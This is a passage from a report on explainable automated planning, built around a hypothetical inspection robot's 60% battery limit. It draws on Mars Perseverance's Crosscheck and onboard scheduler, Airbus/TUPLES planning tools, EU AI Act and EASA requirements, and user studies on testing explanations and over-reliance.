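Templates can also supply all the wording. In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues use them to report what an underwater vehicle is doing. If the vehicle has to abandon an action, the system tells the operator the type of fault and its risk level, such as a high-risk water leak, and then that it is working out a new plan. The messages come from structured fault reports, so they can't contain a reason that isn't in the report. But the operator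 can't ask why a leak counts as high risk, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the messages help anyone.

If the lookup finds nothing, the program should print a fixed sentence, such as "There is no recorded reason for this rule", and name the person to ask. The language model shouldn't decide whether to report that the reason is missing. Fouilhé and colleagues instruct their explanation translator that it "can always give a good explanation" from the information provided. This is reasonable in their system because the software has already computed the conflicts. With an empty context record, the same instruction would encourage the model to make something up.

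For the 60% limit, it is sensible to fetch the record by exact match, copy its figures with a program and use a fixed sentence wherever information is missing. The language model can then interpret the question and connect the parts, because mistakes in those tasks are easier to notice.

### "Why recharge, when we are late?"

Suppose the robot has finished tank A and just reached the charger, and the operator types this question. The service replies that it understands the question as "Why can't the robot skip the recharge and go straight to tank B?" The operator confirms, and gets this answer:

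| Answer | Origin |
|---|---|
| The robot has 50% charge, and the inspection of tank B requires 60%. | Planning model and battery gauge |
| Skipping the recharge would save 30 minutes. The robot would finish tank B in 15 minutes instead of 45. | Planner, using a copy of the model with the limit at 50 |
| The limit ensures that the robot can escape in an emergency. It allows 25 points for the trip, 20 for the escape route and 15 for sensor error. | Context record, from the hazard analysis |
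| The 20 points are an estimate for the long escape route, which applies because the west exit is closed. | Context record, from the hazard analysis |
| The west exit is still closed. | Control room, just now |
| If the robot left now, it would have 25 points after the trip. It needs 35 for the escape route and sensor error, so it would be 10 short. | Calculated from the model and the context record |
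| Only the safety manager may waive the limit, and only for this trip. | Context record, from the plant's safety rules |

The planner alone could have supplied the first two rows, which make skipping the recharge look attractive. The other rows show what the plant would give up for those 30 minutes. The service doesn't recommend either choice, because weighing a delay against an escape reserve is the safety manager's job. Ho and colleagues similarly limit their rover assistant, which can run the planner and explain the results but doesn't tell scientists what to do.

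If the control room didn't respond, the fifth row would have to record that nobody has confirmed whether the exit is closed. The limit would stay at 60 in the meantime.

The answer also depends on when the operator asks. Before the robot set out, visiting tank B first was another way to avoid the recharge, so the service would have had to mention the unexplained rule that tank A comes first. Now that the robot has inspected tank A, that option is gone, and mentioning it would only lengthen the answer.

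The operator might then ask whether a waiver down to 55% would help. It wouldn't, because the robot has only 50%. In a keynote for ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), a workshop on explainable planning, Mark Keane discusses such "even if" explanations, which describe a change that makes no difference. He notes that people can find them counterintuitive and often need a further explanation. An operator told only that the robot would have to recharge even with a limit of 55% might conclude that the limit isn't the cause. The service should add that the recharge becomes unnecessary at 50%.

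### A short version for a busy operator

An operator under time pressure needs something closer to this:

> The robot is recharging because its battery is at 50%. It needs 60% to enter Tank B so that it can still get out in an emergency. Going now would save 30 minutes but leave its reserve 10 percentage points short. Only the safety manager can allow that.

This leaves out the arithmetic and the sources, which the operator should be able to open with one tap. People also left out detail when Krarup and colleagues asked them to explain why one plan was better than another. But the words "in an emergency" have to stay so that the operator knows what the limit is for.

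Software could choose between the two versions automatically. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) present COMPASS, a system that adjusts an explanation's tone, detail and layout to the user's role and to its estimate of their attention and understanding. They point out that an explanation suited to a roboticist earlier in a shift may be a burden later on. They evaluated this proof of concept on construction and agriculture examples and in a study with 32 people.

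In a plant, such a system should be allowed to shorten an answer, but not to leave out the purpose of a safety limit or the name of the person who can waive it. An estimate that the operator is tired is a reason to put the safety information first.

Even a short answer is of little use if it arrives late. The rover assistant took about 11 seconds per question. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all the conflicts before their study so that participants wouldn't have to wait. At the plant, the recharge is in the plan before the robot leaves, so the service could also prepare most of the answer in advance and check only the battery and the west exit when somebody asks.

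## Practice in space and aviation, and what safety rules require

NASA's Perseverance rover is the closest real counterpart to the inspection robot. It has an automated planner, a tool that explains why the planner left something out of a plan, and a minimum battery charge that can't be justified from the planner's model alone. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have published detailed accounts of all three. Aviation has less experience with explainable planners, but an aviation regulator has written down what an explanation should offer a pilot.

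### Why an activity doesn't fit

On most earlier Mars rovers, people built each day's schedule by hand, with fixed start times and generous margins. For Perseverance, people choose the activities and a planning program, called a scheduler, decides when each one happens. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how it works. Each activity has a duration, allowed start times, the equipment it needs and any activities that must come first. The whole schedule must also stay within limits such as a minimum battery charge.

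The scheduler takes activities in order of priority, gives each a time that satisfies every constraint, and never moves it again. This keeps it fast enough for the rover's computer, where it runs several thousand times slower than on a laptop. But an activity placed early can leave no room for a later one. Science planners treat every activity they submit as mandatory, so they want to know why one is missing. They can use a tool called Crosscheck to find out in two stages.

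Crosscheck first uses a binary search to find the point at which the failed activity stopped fitting. Suppose the 40th activity in the order fails. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only the first 20 activities and the failed one. If the failed activity now fits, the obstacle is among the later activities. Otherwise, it is among the first 20. Crosscheck halves the range each time, so it needs at most six runs to find the obstacle.

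A binary search would give the wrong result if an activity failed only because something it needs had not yet been added to the schedule. For example, an activity may require the drill to be stowed, but a partial schedule may not yet contain the activity that stows it. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the schedule contains every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

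The second stage looks for the constraints responsible. For each of seven types of constraint, the scheduler computes the valid intervals, which are the times when the constraint would hold for the activity's full duration. The activity can be scheduled only where the valid intervals for all the constraints overlap. Crosscheck looks first for a single constraint with no valid interval, then for pairs with no overlap, then for groups of three, and so on. It stops at the smallest failing sets, which are minimal conflicts like those that planners compute for goals. The number of possible sets doubles with each added constraint, but in realistic plans the largest failing set has contained three constraints.

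In one published failure, an activity had to follow another, which Agrawal and colleagues call its parent. The times after the parent overlapped neither with the activity's allowed start times nor with the times when its equipment was free. Some invented times show what this means:

| Constraint | When it holds |
|---|---|
| The parent activity has finished | 14:00 to 17:00 |
| The activity may start | 10:00 to 12:00 |
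| The equipment is free | 09:00 to 13:00 |

Crosscheck reports that the first row conflicts with both the second and the third. Agrawal and colleagues consider changing the equipment unrealistic and think it unlikely that a planner could drop the dependency. They suggest moving the parent or widening the start window. But widening the window to 16:00 would remove only the conflict with the second row, because the equipment would still be busy after 13:00. Moving the parent to the early morning could remove both conflicts.

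### What Crosscheck leaves to people

People who know the mission provided the advice about which constraints can realistically change. In another example, an activity clashed with a radio session. A planner could widen the activity's start window or change the rule about what may run during radio sessions, but Agrawal and colleagues note that only the first is feasible in practice. Crosscheck identifies the constraints in a conflict, but in 2020 explicit suggestions for changing them were still future work.

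Energy failures need even more judgement because no single activity causes them. If an activity would take the battery below its minimum, Crosscheck can list everything that used energy earlier, with the largest users first. In a published example, heating the drive system and the robotic arm accounts for about 92% of the energy listed. Heating takes longer in the colder Martian morning, so moving a drive to later in the day might save enough energy. The list can be misleading because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, and these can't have caused the shortage.

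Even the explanation "not enough energy" only gives a model's prediction. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mission was using three power models that nobody had reconciled. The ground model is pessimistic, so operators mark some activities as optional so that the model leaves out their energy use, and the rover then often has enough power to run them. An investigator who read "optional" in the file might conclude that the scientists hardly cared about the activity, when operators may have used the label to get around a pessimistic forecast.

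According to Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, a planned drive can't take the rover's battery below 40%. Crosscheck can show that this limit excluded an activity but not why the limit is 40%, which is the rover's version of "Why 60%?". The likely reason is in *Battery System Design, Testing, and Operation for the Mars Perseverance Rover*, by West, Smart and Herman (2021). The battery had to survive more than 2,010 cycles over three Earth years, with no cycle using more than 60% of its capacity. Operators also check every sol, or Martian day, that the charge has not fallen below 40%. Using at most 60% of a full charge leaves at least 40%, so the limit probably protects the battery's lifespan.

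That is an inference from two numbers that add up to 100, and West and colleagues don't make the connection. Sparing the battery was a plausible but wrong reason for the inspection robot's limit. For Perseverance it is probably the right reason, but an operator with only the planning model could not distinguish the two cases.

The reason matters because people may want to change the limit. Perseverance landed in February 2021, so the three years in the specification ended in early 2024, yet Waldram still gives 40% in March 2025. Waldram mentions letting the battery run lower as one way to use energy the rover would otherwise waste. Keeping the limit may be wise if the mission needs the battery for many more years. Anyone who wanted to go below 40% would have to ask the battery engineers, and a context record could list whom to ask and the assumptions behind the original figure.

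The scheduler's input also leaves out scientific importance. Agrawal and colleagues explain that simple rules set the first priorities and an automatic procedure then adjusts them to get better schedules, so a high priority may only mean that an activity was hard to fit in. If a weather measurement and a photograph of a rock compete for the same energy, the science team has to decide which one it can give up.

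Some of the rover's behaviour looks pointless without knowledge of the hardware. Waldram gives the example of a heater for the arm that handles samples. Switching the heater on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm, which could damage the arm or spoil its force measurements. Operators therefore force the rover to stay awake through several activities, although the scheduler would normally let it sleep to save energy. The scheduler can show that a constraint kept the rover awake, but the reason for the constraint is in a numbered problem report.

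A rule can even originate in a software fault. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that testing of the onboard version of the scheduler found 57 anomalies. Engineers either corrected the software or adopted a workaround, such as a new flight rule for operators to follow. If they later fix the fault, the rule may no longer be needed, just as the robot's long escape allowance is no longer needed once the west exit reopens. Around the time of the landing, software checked only about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules and people checked the rest, so a schedule with no failures in Crosscheck could still break a rule.

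Hazelrig and colleagues also describe workarounds for heating that users can't see at all, so the rover occasionally appears to do things that should be physically impossible. The team hid such details partly on purpose, because they had found it very hard to train every operator in the software's quirks. This is reasonable for daily planning, but someone still has to be able to look up the reason when the rover does something strange.

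### What users thought of it

Crosscheck's intended users tried it in weekly sessions during its development. They created plans, ran the scheduler and diagnosed the failures. They could usually tell what to change just from the short notes attached to a failed activity. Some found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar, and they needed to know that the scheduler works in priority order to understand everything on the screen. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that new users would need more training.

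This feedback is more relevant than a test on students because it came from the tool's intended users, working on realistic plans. But the developers reported it before the landing and gave no figures for how many users took part or how often they were right. It also concerns whether users could repair a schedule, which they can do without knowing why the battery limit is 40%.

Continued use is better evidence that Crosscheck helps. It was part of daily operations by March 2021, according to Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) reported in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that operators also used it to understand constraints on activities they had scheduled by hand. It was still among the mission's tools in February 2025, when Connell, Reich and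 colleagues (2025) presented *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*.

### Letting the rover change its own schedule

Since October 2023, the same scheduling method has also run on the rover. If an activity finishes early, for example, the onboard planner can start the next one sooner or let the rover sleep. According to the conference abstract *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the planner's record up to December 2025 covers more than 400 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 activities. On average, the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day.

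People now approve and send activities and constraints rather than exact times, and the rover chooses within those constraints. Hazelrig and colleagues first considered simulating every way a day might turn out, but settled on simulating the most likely one and relying on the constraints and the rover's fault protection to keep the rest acceptable. Nobody sees the final schedule before the rover carries it out, so an outdated constraint can do more harm than it could when a person reviewed every start time.

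JPL introduced the planner in small steps. Waldram and an earlier talk by Chien (2025), also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, describe this sequence:

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | Three trials on Mars: about 30 minutes with dummy activities, then radio sessions and sleep, then a full sol of real work |
| July 2023 | More than 150 staff attend training, with over ten hours of material |
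| August 2023 | Full rehearsal using a near-identical rover on Earth |
| October 2023 | First release, which can shift and shorten activities but keeps their order |
| Later | Second release, which can reorder activities and add optional ones |

For about the first six months, a specialist in the new planner also sat in on daily planning and could explain the planner's behaviour while the rest of the team was learning. Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning trust was often harder than developing the software.

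Part of the training aimed to lower operators' expectations of the planner. Hazelrig and colleagues taught them to expect that nine times out of ten an activity would start as early as they had allowed, even if that wasted energy. Experienced operators had assumed that the planner would minimise heating and time awake. Knowing one general fact about the planner's behaviour can prevent many questions about individual schedules.

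By March 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports concerned the new system, and none had forced the team back to the old method. In a 2025 talk, Chien presented an informal analysis in which 96% of optional activities over more than 300 sols had run successfully. These are JPL's own figures. They show that the planner works and that operators kept using it, but they don't separate the effect of explanations from the effects of testing, training and the extra science that the planner made possible.

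### Aircraft parts and flight diversions

TUPLES, a European research project on trustworthy planning, studied two aviation problems with very different stakes. One is storing aircraft parts on the ground, and the other is flight diversion, when an aircraft lands somewhere other than its planned destination.

The storage problem comes from Airbus, which moves large parts such as wings between its factories in Beluga cargo aircraft. Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues explain in *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations* that each part travels on a frame called a jig. Staff store the jigs in long racks and can remove only the one at either end. To reach a jig in the middle, they must first move others to another rack, and each swap takes about 30 minutes. Replanning by hand after a change can take engineers up to two hours.

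The TUPLES tool lets engineers add conditions, such as making fewer than two swaps or keeping one rack empty. If no plan meets all the conditions, the tool reports a minimal conflict. For example, it may be impossible to make fewer than two swaps and keep one rack empty while a trailer is out for maintenance. The engineers can then relax a condition or delay a part.

The tool has two ways of finding conflicts. The first tests whether a set of conditions has a plan by using a fast but incomplete planner, which can miss plans that exist. The tool may then report a conflict between compatible conditions, and an engineer might delay a part unnecessarily. The second uses a different planner and focuses on listing all the conflicts.

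Planning engineers tried the tool at the Airbus site in Hamburg in May 2025. Eifler and colleagues report that the users valued its advice when time was short, felt less stress and kept full control of the final plan. They give no measurements of whether the explanations led to better plans.

Airbus and TUPLES also organised a competition on the Beluga problem, one part of which was about explaining the planner's decisions to a person. A team from Linköping University won that part in 2025. According to WASP, a Swedish research programme that funds some of the team, their system generates hypothetical scenarios that highlight the important features of the real problem, and a language model then explains the reasoning to engineers without a background in AI. The scenarios play much the same role as the foils in contrastive explanations.

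This approach suits questions whose answers change when the planning problem changes. Operators could also ask questions for which no scenario would help. The sorting test asks whether the true answer could differ while the planning files stay the same:

| Question | Could the answer differ? | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why put this jig on rack 2 rather than rack 3? | No | Planner, by trying rack 3 |
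| Why is there no plan without a swap? | No | Conflict analysis |
| What would the plan be if rack 2 closed tomorrow? | No | Planner, by removing rack 2 |
| Which condition should we relax? | Yes, because the options have different costs outside the model | Logistics and production staff |
| Why keep one rack empty? | Yes | Whoever set the condition |
| Is the trailer really unavailable? | Yes | Maintenance team |

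The empty rack is like the robot's 60%. It might be a reserve for an unexpected delivery or a habit from a busier period. A scenario where the rack can be filled would show only how many extra swaps are needed to keep it empty.

Beluga planning is industrial logistics. A bad plan can block the racks and delay production, which could cost Airbus millions of euros, but the tool isn't used to make flight decisions. Even the part of the demonstrator that Eifler and colleagues call "safety" measures how far a plan falls short of the best one.

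Flight diversion directly affects the safety of people on board. CORDIS's *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations*, a progress report on the European Commission's research site, says that the TUPLES team hopes to make passengers safer and pilots less stressed. By March 2024, the project had a formal specification, a set of measures and a simulator for each of its use cases, and had begun preliminary evaluations.

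Suppose a diversion planner recommends an airport 25 minutes away when another is 10 minutes away. It can explain that the model rules out the nearer runway as too short when wet. The crew may also need to know whether the runway is still wet, how old the report is and how much margin the required length includes. If there is smoke in the cabin, a captain might accept a smaller margin to land 15 minutes sooner. The crew has far less time to check these things than an engineer planning the next Beluga flight, so the favourable reaction in Hamburg is weak evidence that the same explanations would work in a cockpit.

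### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers software that infers outputs such as recommendations or decisions from its input. Its introductory text includes systems that reason from a symbolic representation of a task, which describes most planners well. But the duties that matter most for explanations apply only to high-risk systems. A planner can become high-risk in two main ways:

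- It is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.
- Its intended use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Chemical plants are not named on that list, so the inspection robot's planner would be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component under the first route. The plant would need legal advice on whether it does. The Beluga tool looks unlikely to be high-risk under either route, because it arranges storage and controls no safety function.

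Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, limits and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 12 also requires automatic logging.

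Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but only to a person whom the decision significantly affects in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the output of a system on the list of high-risk uses, excluding the infrastructure uses. The person can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An operator who wants to know why a robot is recharging would normally not have this right, and would have to rely on the duties of transparency and oversight.

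These high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the product route. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### What the aviation regulator asks

EU lawmakers have to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when they write aviation rules, but most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and other products under the EU's civil aviation law. A diversion planner in a cockpit would therefore have to satisfy aviation rules, for which the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the technical work.

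EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The paper separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from operational explainability, which is for end users such as pilots. A company seeking approval should identify which outputs need an explanation, then make each explanation clear, relevant to the user's decision, suitably detailed and available at the right time. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and the system should indicate how reliable its output is.

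This fits the crew's questions about the runway well, but the paper is only guidance and covers machine learning. It doesn't cover a planner that only searches a hand-written model, though it could cover parts of a planner that combines learning and search, as studied in TUPLES. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which also focuses mainly on systems that learn from data. The proposal isn't binding, but it indicates where the rules are heading.

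None of these texts mentions "Why 60%?" or asks for a context record. Engineers can make a good case that such records help to meet the requirements, but that case is their own interpretation:

| Text | What it asks for | What an engineer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | They need the reason for a safety limit, not just its value |
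| AI Act, Article 14 | People can override or stop the system | Whoever may waive a limit must know what it protects |
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system logs events automatically | The log should identify the version of each limit and its reason |
| EASA's concept paper | Explanations are relevant, timely and valid | The system should name the source and age of outside facts |

The first inference is the most open to dispute. A manufacturer could argue that an operator who reads "the robot needs 60% charge" can interpret the output. That argument is weaker if the operator can override the limit, because under Article 14 the overseer should understand the system's limitations. Plant managers who want to rely on the shorter explanation should get the regulator's view before approval.

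### Before approval, during execution and after an incident

Whatever the law eventually requires, people need different information at different times. For the inspection robot and its 60% limit, it would be roughly this:

| When | What must be available | What the tools described supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | The limit, its reason and evidence, and tests showing that the planner respects it | Tests linked to requirements, and the cost of each constraint | The reason and its evidence |
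| During execution | Why the robot is recharging, whether the reason still holds, and who may waive the limit | The constraint that forces the recharge | Today's conditions and the authority to waive |
| After an incident | The model, inputs, reasons and approvals as they stood at the time | A reconstruction of the planner's decisions | Dated copies of the reasons and approvals |

JPL's testing is a good model for the first row. Parjan and Gaines describe a table that linked every requirement to the tests that provided evidence for it. For the first release, 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements. An approver can use such a table to check whether the planner meets each requirement, but also needs to know whether the requirements are right.

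Parjan and Gaines give the reason for one requirement. The first release had to handle a pool of up to 100 activities because trials had shown that plans for several sols needed more activities than expected. Adding a column for such reasons would take little work while the people who wrote the requirements are still on the project.

Which explanations are useful during execution depends on the time available. Perseverance's operators can contact the rover only at certain times, so they can't ask about a decision while the rover is making it. They use Crosscheck before sending the plan and study the rover's data afterwards. The inspection robot's operator and a diverting crew need answers before the decision is final. The Beluga tool can show them how to compare alternatives quickly, but neither its description nor Crosscheck's includes a way to confirm that a reason from outside the planning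 model still holds. To confirm this, a plant would have to connect its explanation service to the control room, and an airline would need a link to current runway reports.

The Mars team can explain the rover's decisions most completely after an incident. The rover can't send home every step of its reasoning, since it may build from 5 to 55 schedules in a sol. Instead, it sends a snapshot of each schedule with its starting and final conditions (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). Engineers then rerun the rover's own scheduling code from those conditions to recreate every step. Another program rebuilds the day's plan with the actual times of events.

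An ordinary simulation on the ground would be less reliable for this purpose, because it uses predicted temperatures and battery charge. The plant could use the same method by saving the 70% reading, the planning model and the planner version for every run. An investigator could then reproduce the decision to recharge, or discover that someone had changed the limit to 40% and the planner had skipped the recharge.

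Rerunning the planner can't recover the reason for the limit, the state of the west exit that day or the safety manager's permission. The plant has to save those separately, with dates. It should do the same for any part of a plan that comes from a generative model, which may give a different answer when rerun. NASA has used generative AI to help plan two of Perseverance's drives, the second on 10 December 2025.

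## Testing explanations and keeping them current

Suppose the west exit reopened this morning and nobody has updated the context record for the 60% limit. An operator who has just walked in through that exit asks why the robot is recharging, and the explanation service replies that the robot needs 60% because the west exit is closed. The reply matches the planning model, which requires 60%, and the hazard analysis, which gives the closed exit as the reason, but it is out of date.

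The recharge is still correct, so nobody would notice the fault by watching the robot. An accurate reply would be that the exit has reopened, but the 60% limit applies until the lead hazard analyst reviews it.

### Four tests

An explanation can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a plant should test four properties separately:

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true to the model | Recompute it, then change the element it cites and see whether the plan changes as expected | With the limit at 50, the recharge should disappear |
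| The stated reason is true to its source | Someone other than the record's author compares the two | The hazard analysis allows 25, 20 and 15 points for the same purposes |
| The record is still valid | Check every validity condition today | The control room confirms that the west exit is closed |
| The user decides better with the explanation | Compare decisions with and without it, including cases where the plan is wrong | Operators stop a plan that leaves out a necessary recharge |

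The explanation that cites the closed exit is true to the model and to its source, but the record behind it is no longer valid.

Software can do most of the checking against the model, and it should also check explanations that people write. When Krarup and colleagues asked people why one plan was worse than another, 48 of the 265 reasons extracted from the answers had no effect on the difference between the plans. Participants often blamed the time a satellite needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although it could do this while doing something else.

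The check must also distinguish a task that has no plan from one where the planner ran out of time. To test their method for contrastive questions, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions automatically and gave the planner a few minutes for each. The planner found no plan for 86 of them, but nobody had proved those tasks unsolvable. Other questions led to better plans than the original. In one case, the plan's duration fell from about 256 time units to 171, so an explanation that called the original the fastest would have been false.

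To compare a reason with its source, the checker should read the hazard analysis and write down the reason for the limit before opening the record. Someone who reads the record first may interpret the source to match its wording. A program can compare the figures, but a person has to confirm that the 20 points are for the escape route.

### What user studies have measured

Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires experiments with people. In six studies, researchers gave participants model-based explanations of plans and measured the effects. None of the studies gave participants the reason for a rule.

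Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, provide the best evidence about decisions. They gave participants tasks with more goals than any plan could achieve, a fixed number of points for each goal, and a bonus for a high score. Half the participants could ask why a plan missed a goal and learn which other goals they would have to give up. Each task had 100 participants:

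| Task | Optional goals | Minimal conflicts | Effect of explanations on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | Higher throughout |
| Parcel transport | 15 | 37 | Significantly higher from about 15 minutes |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference |

These results may slightly overstate the benefit of the explanations. The researchers excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked for one, and could not apply the same filter to the other group. The people excluded may also have made less effort.

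Participants also knew exactly what each goal was worth, whereas a plan doesn't show an operator the value of the escape reserve. Fouilhé and colleagues used a similar points system. In their language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but this could be because keener participants both asked more questions and scored higher.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation with a simulated search-and-rescue robot. In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and justified its routes by correcting a teammate's outdated map. Most marked every difference between the two maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most gave only the corrections needed to show the route was the best, as the algorithm for minimally complete explanations does.

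In another experiment, 27 people played the robot's commander and judged routes on 12 maps. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best available, and lost 20 for a mistake and 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually judged correctly, and most participants said their trust in the robot had grown.

Trusting this robot was safe because its map was always right. The researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route but never showed anyone such a route. With the reopened exit, however, the system's map is outdated and the operator has the current information.

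In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding diagrams makes such corrections easier to understand. Participants planned a parcel delivery from a description that contained an error, such as the wrong starting place for the parcel. They then received an explanation of the error, answered seven questions and corrected their plans. The analysis covered 169 of the 200 participants, leaving out 30 who had failed to make a valid first plan and one other.

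| | Diagrams and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 86 | 83 |
| Correct answers (out of 7) | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Participants who corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Average time for a successful correction | 203 seconds | 251 seconds |

Only the difference in correct answers was statistically significant. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly but still submitted a faulty plan. Kumar and colleagues plausibly attribute this to typing errors, but a plant should still measure decisions directly rather than infer them from a comprehension score.

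Satisfaction is an even weaker substitute. In their second study, Krarup and colleagues had 20 volunteers use their system to understand a warehouse plan. Ten saw the original and alternative plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The reported p-value of about 0.0000001 is very small for 20 people, probably because the test treated each person's answers as independent. The researchers did not measure whether anyone chose a better plan, and one participant who had the highlighting still wanted an explanation of "the rules for the plan".

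*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to contextual knowledge, though it did not involve planning. Participants read everyday statements and then a fact that contradicted them. For example, they might read that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and then that a particular worried person concentrates easily. One explanation is that this person copes well with worry. In the first experiment, 62 people wrote their own explanations. In two more, with 60 people each, the researchers supplied explanations and asked participants how they would revise their beliefs.

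Vasileiou and colleagues classed 83%, 86% and 67% of the revisions in the three experiments as larger than necessary. The first two figures are debatable because the researchers treated any change to a general rule as large, even when the explanation was about an exception to that rule. The third experiment is more convincing because they counted the changes. When one change would have removed the contradiction, participants made between two and three on average.

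Operators may react to the reopened exit in the same way. If they hear that the main reason for the long escape route has gone, they might dismiss the whole limit, although the robot still needs 45%. So a test should include questions about what has not changed. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a 2024 seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues suggest a "teach-back" test, in which users explain the solution to someone else. An operator who teaches a colleague that the robot no longer needs a reserve has misunderstood the explanation, even if they were satisfied with it.

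### Do explanations make wrong advice more convincing?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation could reduce both, but it could also make people accept all advice more readily, correct or not.

There is little evidence from planning. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A language model produced the plans and was right half the time. On average, participants judged 1.52 out of two plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, a significant improvement. Their trust in the planner did not change significantly.

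But the researchers wrote these explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct, so participants could have scored full marks just by believing them. The study shows that accurate warnings help, but it doesn't show what happens when a wrong plan comes with a plausible reason.

Chen and colleagues also let participants choose a step from which the language model should revise its plan. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version, and the average number of correct judgements fell to 1.38. Neither difference was significant. The researchers suggest that participants may have assumed that revising a plan had corrected it. Operators who ask a planner for alternatives could make the same assumption.

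Results from other kinds of decision are less reassuring. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people made tutoring decisions with help from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. People who got no suggestions did significantly better. When the suggestion came with written reasoning alone, tutors did not do significantly better than lay people, so a plant should not rely on experience to protect its operators from a well-written but wrong explanation.

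*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on industrial decision support, cites earlier work that links more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

Showing sources may help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. This is a good reason to show operators where the 60% comes from. Showing the source would not expose the outdated explanation, though, because the hazard analysis does mention a closed exit. The operator also needs to see the date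 of the record and the conditions it depends on.

A plant could test contextual explanations by giving one group of operators only the plan, another group a model-based explanation as well, and another group both of these and the context record. The test should include two kinds of error:

- **A mistyped limit of 40.** The plan skips the recharge, but the quantities in the record add up to 60. Operators with the record should catch this error more often than the others.
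- **An outdated record.** The record gives the west exit as closed, while a notice from the control room gives it as open. Operators with the record might do worse than the others.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance* recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In a combined score, an operator who accepts every plan scores 90% if 18 of 20 test plans are correct.

### An audit of 40 questions

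Experiments like this are occasional, but a plant can audit its question log every month. Suppose an auditor takes 40 logged questions and sorts them by whether they need contextual knowledge. The auditor then checks each reply against the planner, the source and the current state of the plant:

| Type of question | Number | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Needs only the model | 26 | 26 |
| Needs contextual knowledge; record is current | 7 | 7 |
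| Needs contextual knowledge; record is out of date | 2 | 0 |
| Needs contextual knowledge; no record exists | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 33 |

The overall score is 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. On the 14 questions that need contextual knowledge, the score is 7 out of 14, or 50%.

The plant should report the 50% separately because the overall score depends heavily on what people ask. Suppose only four of next month's 40 questions need contextual knowledge, and the service again answers half of those correctly. The overall score would rise to 38 out of 40, or 95%, even though nobody had improved any records. This could easily happen if operators stopped asking "Why 60%?" because they never got a useful answer.

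If the 14 questions are a random sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%, not exactly 50%, so the auditor should combine several months of results before announcing a trend.

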